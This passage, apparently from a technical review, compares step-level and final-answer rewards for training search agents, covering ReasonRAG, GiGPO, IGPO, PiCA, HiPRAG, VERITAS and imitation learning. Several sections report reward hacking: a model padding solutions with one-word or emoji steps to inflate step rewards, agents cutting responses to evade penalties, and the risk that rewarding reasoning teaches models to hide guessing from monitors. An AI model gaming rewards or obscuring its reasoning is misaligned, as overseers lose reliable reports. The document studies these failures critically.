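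The software paired better steps with worse ones and dropped duplicates and near-equal pairs, which left 13,289 pairs from 4,603 questions. Only about a quarter of the pairs concern queries. Zhang, Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better step in each pair relative to the worse one. This training needs no new attempts or searches.

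The table gives exact match averaged over five question sets.

| Training | Questions | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% |
| Imitating the preferred steps | About 5,000 | 23.9% |
| Final-answer reward | About 5,000 | 21.3% |
| Final-answer reward | About 10,000 | 32.0% |
| ReasonRAG's step preferences | About 5,000 | 34.5% |
| Search-R1, released version | 90,000 | 32.8% |

The comparison with Search-R1 is not well matched, because ReasonRAG was trained on questions from three of the five test sets and Search-R1 on questions from only one, HotpotQA. The count of 90,000 also seems too low, since StepSearch's developers put it at 170,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained their own agents on final answers, and these are a better comparison. With about 5,000 questions, the final-answer agent did no better than the untrained one, but doubling the questions raised its score by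 almost 11 points. This suggests that the smaller run was too short or never started improving, and more passes over the same questions might have fixed this.

The step-trained agent beat the one trained on 10,000 questions by 2.5 points. But GPT-4o explored 9,000 questions and got usable pairs from about half of them, so the two agents drew on almost the same number. ReasonRAG's saving is therefore much smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

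The number of questions also doesn't reflect the work of producing the labels. If the average tree had 20 steps, GPT-4o would have written 180,000 steps, and the process would also have needed a search for every query and a judgement for many of the unfinished attempts. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that step labels take longer to collect than final-answer rewards. They report that ReasonRAG reached higher scores in fewer GPU hours than Search-R1 when both trained on four GPUs, but this comparison appears to exclude labelling.

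Developers can make the labels once and use them to train several models, which is an advantage over a live judge. However, the labelled steps come from GPT-4o, so they may not include the mistakes that a smaller model tends to make.

### A small comparison in arithmetic

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward using the same questions, number of attempts and training steps. The experiment trained a model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with five attempts per problem. The step reward was the share of the model's intermediate calculations that matched the annotated solution, minus a penalty for long answers. The final-answer reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

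| Weight on steps | Weight on the final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

Training on step rewards alone gained about ten points more accuracy from the same number of attempts, with almost no extra computation. Scoring the share of correct steps gives more varied scores than marking the answer right or wrong, so ties were presumably rarer. However, adding a small step reward to the final-answer reward lowered accuracy by more than four points. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflict, but the drop could also be chance variation between runs.

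On 45 problems that Palandye and colleagues examined more closely, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically valid, against 40% for the model trained on final answers. The step-trained model's solutions were also longer, probably because it earned credit for each matching calculation. According to the abstract, step rewards produced more valid reasoning, but this was true only of the mixture with 90% weight on steps, where 60% of solutions were valid.

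This saving depends on GSM8K's worked solutions, which people had already written. A search agent's training questions rarely come with a correct sequence of queries, and several different sequences may work equally well.

### What theory predicts

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes doesn't need vastly more data than learning from steps. They compare two sets of recorded attempts, one with a reward for every step and the other with only each attempt's total. From the totals alone, a learner can look for a function $r$ that assigns rewards to steps so that they add up to the right totals:

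$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r}\sum_{\tau}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R_\tau\right)^2.$$

Here $s_h$ is the agent's situation at step $h$ of attempt $\tau$, $a_h$ is its action, $H$ is the number of steps and $R_\tau$ is the total reward. Jia and colleagues show that the error in estimating how well a new agent would do is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

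where $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new agent is more likely than the recorded one to take some action in some situation.

The number of attempts needed to learn from step rewards also depends on $C$, so learning from outcomes increases that number by a factor that grows only as a power of $H$. The increase can still be large, since the number of attempts in the bound grows with the cube of $H$. But other researchers had expected exponential growth, because learning from total rewards seems to require data that covers whole attempts.

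The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation. An incorrect reward function might overrate the early steps of one attempt and underrate its later steps by the same amount, so the total is still correct. But if other attempts reach the same midpoint by different routes and then continue differently, the errors will not cancel in all of them.

Search training doesn't meet the main conditions:

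- *Coverage.* Suppose an attempt has ten steps with two choices each, the recorded agent chooses at random, and the new agent always makes the first choice. If a situation is just the step number, $C$ is 2. If it includes all the earlier choices, $C$ is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A search agent's situation is its whole transcript, which two attempts rarely share. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for models that write text token by token, coverage of situations amounts to coverage of whole attempts.
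- *Fixed data.* The theorem assumes independent attempts, all recorded in advance from the same policy. GRPO instead collects new attempts from a model that changes throughout training. Jia and colleagues leave that case to future work.
- *The reward itself.* The theorem requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, and the total to be the sum of the true step rewards. With exact match, the natural step reward is 0 for every search and 1 for a correct answer, so knowing it would say nothing about which searches were good.

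Because of the last condition, the theorem also doesn't rule out a saving from evidence labels. It compares two ways of recording the same reward, whereas evidence coverage adds information about the retrieved documents that the final answer doesn't contain.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed gap between the two kinds of reward probably comes from the algorithms. The way the algorithms handle ties is consistent with this. GRPO can't learn from a question when all the attempts get the same reward, whereas Proximal Policy Optimisation, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, can still learn when they all fail. That learning may discourage the failed searches, but it doesn't show the agent a better one.

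Jia and colleagues also examine step rewards that come from running continuations, as in ReasonRAG. If the reward is a step's advantage, meaning the expected result after the step minus the expected result before it, the agent that earns the most step reward also does best on the final task. This can fail if the reward is the expected result itself. They construct a case where the agent that earns the most step reward loses at least a third of the maximum final reward, because it earns step reward repeatedly for being in a promising position. ReasonRAG uses expected results, but only to rank alternatives from the same point, where subtracting the expected result before the step would not change the order.

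## When do step rewards teach steps that look useful but are not?

In the case Jia and colleagues constructed, an agent collects step rewards for staying in a promising position and does worse on the task. Trained language models have learned similar shortcuts. Depending on the reward, they have padded their solutions, searched for documents they already had, or stopped searching too early.

### Padded solutions in mathematics

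In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with Proximal Policy Optimisation. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and a second model, trained to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, added a score for each step. The resulting model was less accurate than one trained with only the final-answer reward.

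The agent's solutions had grown much longer. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote terse steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and then kept adding steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. The scoring model gave these steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score adds to the total, so the agent still gained by writing them, and the solution's total reward reached 146.42. Repeating a sensible step also raised the reward. When Gao and colleagues duplicated an intermediate step in a correct solution, its total reward rose.

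Gao and colleagues tried two remedies and report that both stabilised training. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can never raise the total. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.20 gets −0.30. Clip does encourage solutions with fewer steps, because they have fewer chances to lose points. *Delta* rewards each step with the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so a run of steps with similar scores earns almost nothing.

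Later work has been cautious about step rewards for reasoning. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) concludes that step-scoring models help less as a training reward than as a way to choose among finished solutions, the use Lightman and colleagues tested. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested several ways of dividing reasoning into steps and scored the steps with a judge, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. It reports that none of these worked with any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. A plausible reward for one kind of problem, such as linear algebra, did not suit another, such as logic.

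Penalising length can fail too. According to *Beyond Token Length* (2025), a model penalised for every token may drop its reasoning altogether. The paper's remedy is to count paragraphs instead, although a model could presumably lower that count by merging paragraphs.

### Four rewards, four ways of searching

Zhao and colleagues also ran their 2,000-question test of query quality on the three agents trained with step credit. In this test, an untrained model continues from the same search history. The document percentages are for single queries.

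| | Final answer only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Supporting documents found | 37.23% | 49.58% | 43.09% | 39.76% |
| The same, untrained model | 41.73% | 40.00% | 43.62% | 42.55% |
| Overlap with documents already seen | 4.20% | 10.48% | 40.15% | 26.51% |
| The same, untrained model | 7.87% | 7.64% | 36.02% | 8.66% |
| Exact match | 63.98% | 63.50% | 66.08% | 59.50% |

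GiGPO taught the agent to write better queries but to send fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop in queries to GiGPO's discount, which makes an action worth less the further it is from the final reward. Suppose the agent answers the Burma question correctly in all four attempts. In two it searches once and guesses that the king's father belonged to the same dynasty, and in the other two it searches three times and checks. With the usual discount of 0.95, the first query has a return of 0.95 in the quick attempts and 0.86 in the careful ones. The version of GiGPO in this comparison then divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns this gap into advantages of +1 and −1. This pushes the agent towards the attempts where it didn't check, whereas ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from this group because all four attempts earn the same final reward.

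The pressure to take the quick route is limited because a wrong answer has a return of zero. If the quick route succeeds 60% of the time, the careful route has a higher average return when it succeeds more than about 66.5% of the time. In all five combinations of model and search format, GiGPO's agent averaged between 1.58 and 1.67 searches, fewer than the agent trained on final answers.

IGPO's agent did the opposite and learned to use every search available. No agent with a budget of four turns averaged more than three searches, presumably because the last turn goes to the answer. When Zhao and colleagues raised the budget to 32 turns at test time, IGPO's agent still averaged 3.00 searches. It seems to have learned a fixed routine rather than how to judge when it had enough information.

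This agent's searches overlapped by 40%, only slightly more than the untrained model's (36%) when both continued from the same histories. By the third search there may be little new to find, so the repetition comes mostly from continuing to search and only slightly from the wording of the queries. The extra searches may still have helped, since this agent had the highest accuracy on the 2,000 questions. On the separate test sets, its accuracy matched that of the agent trained with final-answer rewards.

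Zhao and colleagues attribute the habit to IGPO's reward for information gain at every step. They argue that when the final answer is wrong, these rewards dominate the update and push the agent to search more. This can't be the whole explanation. In their version, each step's reward is the change in the log-probability of the right answer, so the rewards in an attempt add up to the total change from start to finish, and a useless search adds nothing. IGPO then subtracts the group's average gain, so a useless search is penalized whenever that average is positive. A repeated search would earn a reward only if seeing the same passages again made the model more confident in the right answer, which is possible.

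The over-searching was also inconsistent. IGPO's agents searched more than the final-answer agents in the two settings with the familiar search format, but no more in the three with Search-R1's tags, where one agent averaged a single search. Doubling the training batch for the 8-billion-parameter model cut its average from 2.99 searches to 1.47. The reward formula therefore does not reliably cause over-searching.

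Tree-GRPO's agent searched about as often as the final-answer agent, but its queries overlapped with earlier results three times as much as the untrained model's. Zhao and colleagues describe its behaviour as intermediate, because comparing branches neither penalizes nor rewards an extra search. This reasoning is consistent with the number of searches but does not explain the repetition.

### Bonuses that cancel

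Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, assigns each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the situation is. Moving from one situation to the next earns

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all but the first and last cancel:

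$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the question, so it is the same for every attempt at that question. If the final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ is always zero, the bonuses add the same constant to each of those attempts, and only the answer reward affects how behaviours rank.

Suppose a correct answer to the Burma question earns a reward of 1, and compare three bonuses with no discounting. The flat bonus adds 0.1 for every search. The shaped bonus uses a potential equal to 0.1 for each of the three facts found so far, and resets it to zero when the agent answers. The coverage bonus uses the same potential but never resets it.

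| Attempt | Flat | Shaped | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all three facts in two searches, answers correctly | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| The same, with eight repeated searches before answering | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Ten useless searches, wrong answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| No search, correct answer from memory | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The flat bonus rewards useless searches, so ten of them with a wrong answer earn as much as a correct answer without a search. Under the shaped bonus, the first attempt earns 0.2 and 0.1 for its two searches and loses 0.3 when it answers, so repeated searches gain nothing.

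The coverage bonus also resists repetition, but it doesn't guarantee that the strategy with the highest reward is the most accurate one. Suppose the agent answers correctly 90% of the time from memory, but only 80% of the time if it first collects all the evidence, because the long passages sometimes confuse it. If only the answer is rewarded, answering from memory earns more on average (0.9 against 0.8). If collecting all the evidence adds a coverage bonus of 0.3, searching earns more (1.1 against 0.9). The evidence rewards of Huang and colleagues work this way when they are part of the reward for the whole attempt, because they add up to the highest coverage the agent reached.

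Someone who wants answers based on evidence may welcome this change. The guarantee preserves the final-answer objective, which rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the agent looked anything up. A shaped reward with a final potential of zero therefore can't teach an agent to search when it can already guess correctly.

Shaping cannot break ties in GRPO if the trainer adds the bonuses to the attempt's total. When every answer in a group is wrong, the totals remain equal. Shaping changes only the timing of the reward, so it helps algorithms that judge an action mainly by the rewards that come soon after it.

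### PiCA: estimating the chance of success

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, build on shaping. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability $f(t)$ that an attempt will end in a correct answer, given everything up to search $t$. The training data were about 60,000 attempts based on MuSiQue. Labels marked the "pivot" steps, in which the agent worked out a sub-question or sub-answer that the solution needs. The potential is $\log f(t)$, so a search earns

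$$r_t = \log f(t) - \log f(t-1).$$

A search that raises the estimated chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4 earns a reward of 0.69, and so does one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8. If the estimate then falls from 0.8 back to 0.4, the agent loses 0.69.

PiCA doesn't meet the condition for the guarantee, because its final potential is zero only for correct answers. By definition, $f$ ends at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the final potential for a wrong answer is, taken literally, minus infinity. This would do no harm if the final potential depended only on correctness, because it would only widen the gap between right and wrong answers. But the rewards come from a trained model's estimates, and an agent could learn to end its attempts in a way that the model overrates.

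It is also unclear how much the timing of the rewards matters here. Liu, Niu and colleagues train with Proximal Policy Optimisation, set so that each action gets credit for all later rewards without discounting. The shaped rewards after an action then add up to the final potential minus the potential before the action. The action can't affect that earlier potential, so in theory the step rewards work like one extra reward at the end of the attempt. In practice, the step rewards are scaled to between −1 and 1, which may keep the intermediate potentials from cancelling exactly. That would also weaken the link to the theory.

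From the third search on, PiCA subtracts a penalty that can grow with each search. Liu, Niu and colleagues added it because summing the rewards might invite reward hacking, a risk that true reward shaping should remove. When they tested the penalty without PiCA's step rewards, training sped up for about 40 steps, but the agent then shortened its responses to avoid the penalty, and its accuracy collapsed after step 100. With both the penalty and the step rewards, response length and accuracy held up. The comparison had no version with the step rewards but no penalty, so we can't tell from it whether the agent would have exploited the step rewards alone.

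Averaged over seven question sets and three runs, PiCA's exact match was 0.396 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.426 with a 7-billion one. The best competing scores, 0.336 and 0.417, both came from TIPS, which rewards increases in the likelihood of the right answer. PiCA's abstract gives the gain at 7 billion parameters as 4.4%, and its introduction gives 2.2%. The scores match the lower figure, a relative gain that amounts to less than one percentage point. The relative gain over final-answer training in the same set-up was larger, at 12.1%. But Jin and colleagues reached 0.389 and 0.434 with rewards for the answer and its format, starting from raw pretrained models of the same sizes, whereas PiCA started from instruction-tuned ones.

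### Rewarding only the searches an agent needs

A flat penalty discourages necessary searches along with wasteful ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, try to tell them apart. Their agent writes its reasoning as a list of steps, each of which either searches or relies on memory, and two tests run during training:

- *Over-search.* The software gives the agent's query to the same model as a plain question, without search results. If another model, GPT-4.1 mini, finds that this answer means the same as the conclusion the agent reached by searching, the search was unnecessary.
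- *Under-search.* GPT-5 mini checks each step that didn't search. If its reasoning or conclusion is wrong, the agent should have searched.

If the agent can name Naratheinkha's father without searching, looking him up counts as over-search. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, count an answer without any search as a fault. The over-search test also compares the agent's answer after searching with its answer from memory, and checks neither against the truth. If the agent misreads a passage and reaches the same wrong answer it would have given from memory, the test marks the search as unnecessary.

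With $A$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and $F$ equal to 1 for the correct format (and 0 otherwise), the reward is

$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4\,A\,F\,\frac{\text{good steps}}{\text{all steps}}.$$

A correct, well-formatted attempt in which three of four steps are good earns 1.3, while a wrong attempt earns 0.2 however well the agent searched. The agent gets no extra reward for good-looking steps that lead to a wrong answer, but also none for partial progress on a hard question. The step bonus only helps rank successful attempts.

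Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested each half of the bonus separately with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy by cover exact match, the share of searches that were unnecessary, and the share of non-search steps that contained errors.

| Bonus depends on | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
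| Under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

In HiPRAG, discouraging only unnecessary searches made the agent tend to avoid searching, and accuracy fell slightly. Discouraging errors from memory produced most of the accuracy gain. Discouraging both raised accuracy by another 0.8 points but more than doubled the error rate in steps without a search. HiPRAG's benefit therefore probably comes more from checking facts than from judging when to search.

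HiPRAG reports cutting over-searching from more than 27% in earlier systems to 2.3%. But the 7-billion-parameter model trained in the new step format without the bonus was already at 5.2%, so the bonus accounts for only about three points of the drop. The bonus had a larger effect on accuracy, which rose from 61.2% to 67.2% for the same model.

Because the bonus depends on the share of good steps, an agent could also raise it by adding trivial ones. If two of three steps are good, the attempt earns 1.27. Adding three steps that state obvious truths, such as "Burma had kings", would raise this to 1.33. Wu, Zhang and colleagues don't penalise steps that are correct but incomplete, because doing so would push the agent to search too much. The possible gain is small and requires a correct answer, unlike the gain from the unlimited padding that Gao and colleagues observed.

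### Rewarding reasoning that uses the evidence

VERITAS rewards the agent's written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues, whose audit found that accurate agents often failed to discuss their search results, added two of their faithfulness measures to the exact-match reward:

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{Information-Think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{Think-Answer}}.$$

They left out the third measure, Think-Search, because they thought agents already did well on it. For Think-Answer, they kept the text match from the audit. For Information-Think, they used the smaller judge they had trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because calling a large judge during training would have been too slow and expensive. The smaller judge has 14 billion parameters and learned from 24,000 labelled examples.

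The agent also trained on exact match alone for the first pass through the data, and the faithfulness weights then rose to their full value over the next half pass. The table compares averages over seven question sets for 7-billion-parameter agents. The two VERITAS rows use the Information-Think reward without the Think-Answer one, which gave the highest accuracy.

| Training reward | Exact match | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
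|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Answer and format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| VERITAS, phased in | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| VERITAS, from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 | not given |

The phased-in agent was more accurate and more faithful. In three further runs it scored 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445 on exact match, so its gain of about 1.3 points over Search-R1 is probably real. The gain in faithfulness is harder to interpret because Zhou and colleagues report using this smaller judge for all subsequent training and evaluation, so the same model supplied the reward and was used to measure the improvement. The gain was also uneven. Information-Think faithfulness rose from 0.762 to 0.933 on Natural Questions, which was part of the training data, but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

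When the reward applied from the start, faithfulness rose further but the gain in accuracy almost vanished. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking and suggest that the early reward kept the agent from exploring other ways to reason. The evidence for hacking is thin. The agent rewarded from the start was no less accurate than Search-R1, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it was slightly more accurate than the phased-in agent (0.429 against 0.423) and much more faithful (0.595 against 0.354). It may have given up a little accuracy for better explanations, which some users would accept. Showing that it gamed the judge would require a person or an independent model to find that its high-scoring reasoning wasn't faithful.

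The format reward did more obvious damage. Jin and colleagues' check covers only the tags, so a thought that only states the next query passes as easily as one that weighs the evidence. Accuracy stayed level, but Think-Answer faithfulness fell from 0.808 to 0.150.

The agent presumably learned that short, empty thoughts were a safe way to keep to the format. The comparison uses only one training run of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of a fall this large. A reward for the answer and the format would not reveal the fall, since both scores looked good.

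### Whether to grade the reasoning at all

Researchers disagree about whether rewards should depend on a model's written reasoning, and VERITAS supports the view that they should. Zhou and colleagues argue that users of a search agent need to be able to follow its reasoning from the question through the evidence to the answer, and that training on answers alone doesn't produce reasoning they can follow. Their results also suggest that explaining itself doesn't make an agent less accurate, at least if the reward is small and arrives late.

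The case against rewarding reasoning is that developers also read it to find out what a model is doing, including whether it is guessing or cheating. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it behaves. Zhou and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 paper on this risk by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*.

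Suppose a search agent recalls that the Louisiana Purchase was signed in Paris, and a passage it retrieves mentions Paris for an unrelated reason. If the agent has learned to present its guess as an inference from the passage, it might satisfy the judge. A developer reading the transcript would then not see that the answer came from memory.

The two sides disagree partly about whether the answer depends on the reasoning, which VERITAS didn't measure. All three faithfulness measures compare one piece of text with another. Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who test this dependence by altering a model's reasoning and checking whether its answer changes. Running the same test on agents trained with and without the faithfulness reward could show whether the reward made answers depend more on the reasoning or only made the reasoning read better.

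Reasoning can also become uninformative when the reward ignores its content, as the thoughts did under the format reward. Developers can instead reward parts of the attempt that are easier to check, such as the documents a query retrieves. HiPRAG does this only partly, because it uses GPT-5 mini to read the reasoning in steps without a search. PiCA's reward model reads the whole attempt.

The developer could also leave the thoughts out of the reward and have the agent write a separate explanation with its answer. A judge would grade the explanation against the sources. GopherCite's raters did something close to this when they checked each claim against its quotation. The explanation could still be a rationalisation, but the developer could compare it with the ungraded thoughts.

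## Is it better to imitate expert browsing than to reward final answers?

Instead of scoring what an agent did, a developer can record good browsing and train the model to reproduce it, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). WebGPT started this way, with about 6,000 demonstrations by people, but newer systems mostly use recordings of a stronger model's browsing.

SFT lowers the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log \pi_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

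where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the recorded transcript, $M$ is the set of tokens that the expert wrote (which leaves out the retrieved text), and $\pi_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to a token after everything before it. Lowering this loss raises the probability of every word in every thought, query and answer.

Imitation is a very dense form of step-level supervision, but it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. In GRPO's terms, it gives every token of a demonstration the same positive advantage and never gives a negative one. If the Search-R1 transcript about the fragrance *Curious* were a demonstration, SFT would reinforce its apparently unnecessary third search as strongly as the two useful ones.

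### Recording a stronger model

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, describe a typical way to make demonstrations:

1. They generate hard questions. One method takes an easy question, searches for facts about something it names, and replaces the name with a description based on those facts. "Which dynasty did Narathu belong to?" could become the Burma question this way, with the same answer.
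2. A stronger model browses the web to answer each question, with several attempts allowed. GPT-4o writes transcripts with short thoughts, and QwQ-Plus, a reasoning model, writes transcripts with long ones.
3. They discard transcripts in the wrong format.
4. They discard transcripts with wrong answers, using GPT-4o as the judge.
5. They discard transcripts with invented content or severe repetition. A model then checks that the remaining ones avoid redundant information, stick to the goal and reason correctly.

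The learner imitates the remaining transcripts. Questions that didn't produce a usable transcript are used in a later stage of reinforcement learning. *WebExplorer* (2025) similarly records a commercial model and keeps only trajectories with correct answers.

Filtering by answer amounts to applying a final-answer reward once, before training. Like that reward, it keeps lucky guesses and discards good searches that ended in a mistake. It also removes every question the expert never solved, so the demonstrations contain no examples of the hardest work. WebDancer's quality check can catch some lucky or wasteful transcripts, but it depends on a model's judgement.

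At each step of the long-thought transcripts, QwQ-Plus received its earlier actions and their results but not its earlier thoughts. Wu, Li and colleagues kept all the thoughts in the transcripts, so the learner imitates a chain of reasoning that QwQ-Plus produced without seeing its earlier thoughts. Some thoughts may therefore repeat or contradict others.

### The early comparison in the Search-R1 setting

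Zhou and colleagues reprint the Search-R1 results for 7-billion-parameter models, including a row for rejection sampling. Here, a model attempts each question several times and is trained to imitate the attempts that reach the right answer. The table shows exact-match scores on four of the seven question sets and the average over all seven.

| Training | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
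|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.183 | 0.031 | 0.181 |
| SFT | 0.318 | 0.121 | 0.217 | 0.066 | 0.207 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.360 | 0.380 | 0.331 | 0.123 | 0.348 |
| Reinforcement learning (Search-R1) | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.433 | 0.196 | 0.431 |

Reinforcement learning scored more than twice as high as SFT, but the SFT row probably doesn't test imitation of browsing. The SFT model was trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which supply questions and answers but no search transcripts. Its scores also look like those of a model that learned to answer without searching. It did much better than the untrained model on Natural Questions, one of its training sets, but worse on PopQA. Jin and colleagues found that SFT also scored below an untrained model given a single retrieval at all three model sizes they tried.

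Rejection sampling is a fairer comparison because, like Search-R1, it trains on whether the final answer is right, and it scored 8.3 points lower. It learns nothing from failed attempts, and it usually imitates a fixed collection of successful ones, whereas reinforcement learning keeps making new attempts as the agent improves. But Jin and colleagues used the same pretrained model for every method, so the imitated attempts presumably came from a model no stronger than the learner. The comparison doesn't show how well an agent would do by imitating a much better teacher.

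### What each stage adds

Newer open-web agents usually learn by imitation first and then from rewards for final answers. *WebShaper* (2025), for example, uses SFT followed by GRPO. A few experiments show what each stage contributes.

Wu, Li and colleagues skipped imitation and trained QwQ, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning alone. On GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, it solved only 5% of the questions in at least one of three attempts. Their best agent, trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, solved 64.1%. They conclude that the imitation stage is essential, because an agent must be able to follow instructions over many steps with several tools.

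However, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ solved 37.8% of the questions in a single attempt with only a prompt, so an agent that scores 5% after training has got worse. The training run may have damaged the model, or it may have required a format that the model didn't know. In either case, the 5% is weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning alone works when it runs properly.

In a less extreme comparison from *WebSailor* (2025), the agent trained by reinforcement learning alone improved more during training than one that first imitated filtered transcripts, but it still scored much lower at the end. The gap was widest on the English version of BrowseComp, the hardest test. The agent trained by reinforcement learning alone also used its tools much less, although its tool use rose steadily.

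This fits how GRPO works, since an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. If imitation raises the agent's success rate from 2% to 10%, the same number of attempts yields about four times as many groups with differing rewards. On easier questions, the agent succeeds often enough to start learning without demonstrations. Search-R1 and ReSearch both learned to search Wikipedia this way.

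The next table separates the stages for three smaller agents. Two come from *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which reports average accuracy over six sets of questions about images. The third comes from Wu, Kuang and colleagues, who developed SSPO and averaged accuracy over BrowseComp, GAIA and FRAMES, a test of factual accuracy and reasoning.

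| Agent | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, Li, Feng and colleagues | 9.1% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| 4B, Li, Feng and colleagues | 41.4% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8B, Wu, Kuang and colleagues | not given | 41.2% | 43.6% |

GRPO added about two points each time, and imitation added far more wherever an untrained score is available for comparison. The largest gain, for the 2-billion-parameter agent, may come mostly from learning how to call the tools. In their survey, Li, Chen and colleagues see teaching this skill as imitation's proper role and leave reinforcement learning to improve the decisions. But the 4-billion-parameter agent, which could already search fairly well, still gained 8.6 points from imitation and 1.9 from GRPO. The table can't show whether a second batch of demonstrations would have helped as much as GRPO did.

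Reinforcement learning seems to make an agent more reliable. In WebDancer, models without prior training in long reasoning solved about as many GAIA questions in one attempt after reinforcement learning as in three attempts before it. They could already find the answers sometimes, and training made them do so more often. QwQ, a reasoning model, gained little accuracy from reinforcement learning but became more consistent.

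The demonstrations and the starting model can matter more than a second stage of training. Wu, Kuang and colleagues' agent scored 11.7% on BrowseComp after imitating about 4,000 transcripts made by WebExplorer's method, with no second stage. For other agents of similar size, they list published scores of 6.7% for WebSailor-7B, 6.3% for DeepDive-9B, which had finished a stage of reinforcement learning, and 8.7% for an 8-billion-parameter MiroThinker, which had finished a stage of preference training. MiroThinker was slightly ahead on GAIA, at 46.6% against 44.8%. The agents used different search tools, so the scores don't rank the training methods. You also can't tell from a published final score how much the last stage of training contributed.

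### When the learner leaves the expert's path

Li, Chen and colleagues name two weaknesses of SFT. *Imitation bias* means that the agent copies one way of breaking up a question when others would also work. *Exposure bias* arises because the agent trains only on situations that the expert reached, so its first mistake puts it in a situation that no demonstration covers, and it then makes more mistakes.

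An experiment in WebDancer suggests that browsing learned by imitation is fragile. Wu, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for ten passes on 69 correct transcripts from GAIA's development set, then tested it on the same set. It scored 37.4%. They take this as a sign that stable behaviour is hard to get on the open web, where pages and search results change. A slightly different result early in a search could make the agent depart from the steps it had memorised.

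A model can also copy the form of expert reasoning without learning the skill. Wu, Li and colleagues trained three models on short thoughts from GPT-4o and on long ones from QwQ-Plus. In most "invalid" attempts, the model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit.

| Learner | Solved in three attempts, short thoughts | Solved in three attempts, long thoughts | Invalid, short | Invalid, long |
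|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, weaker | 34.0% | 35.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Instruction-tuned, stronger | 42.7% | 45.6% | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Reasoning model | 44.7% | 58.3% | 1.0% | 13.3% |

The reasoning model gained nearly 14 points from the long thoughts, while the instruction-tuned models gained two or three and had many more failed attempts.

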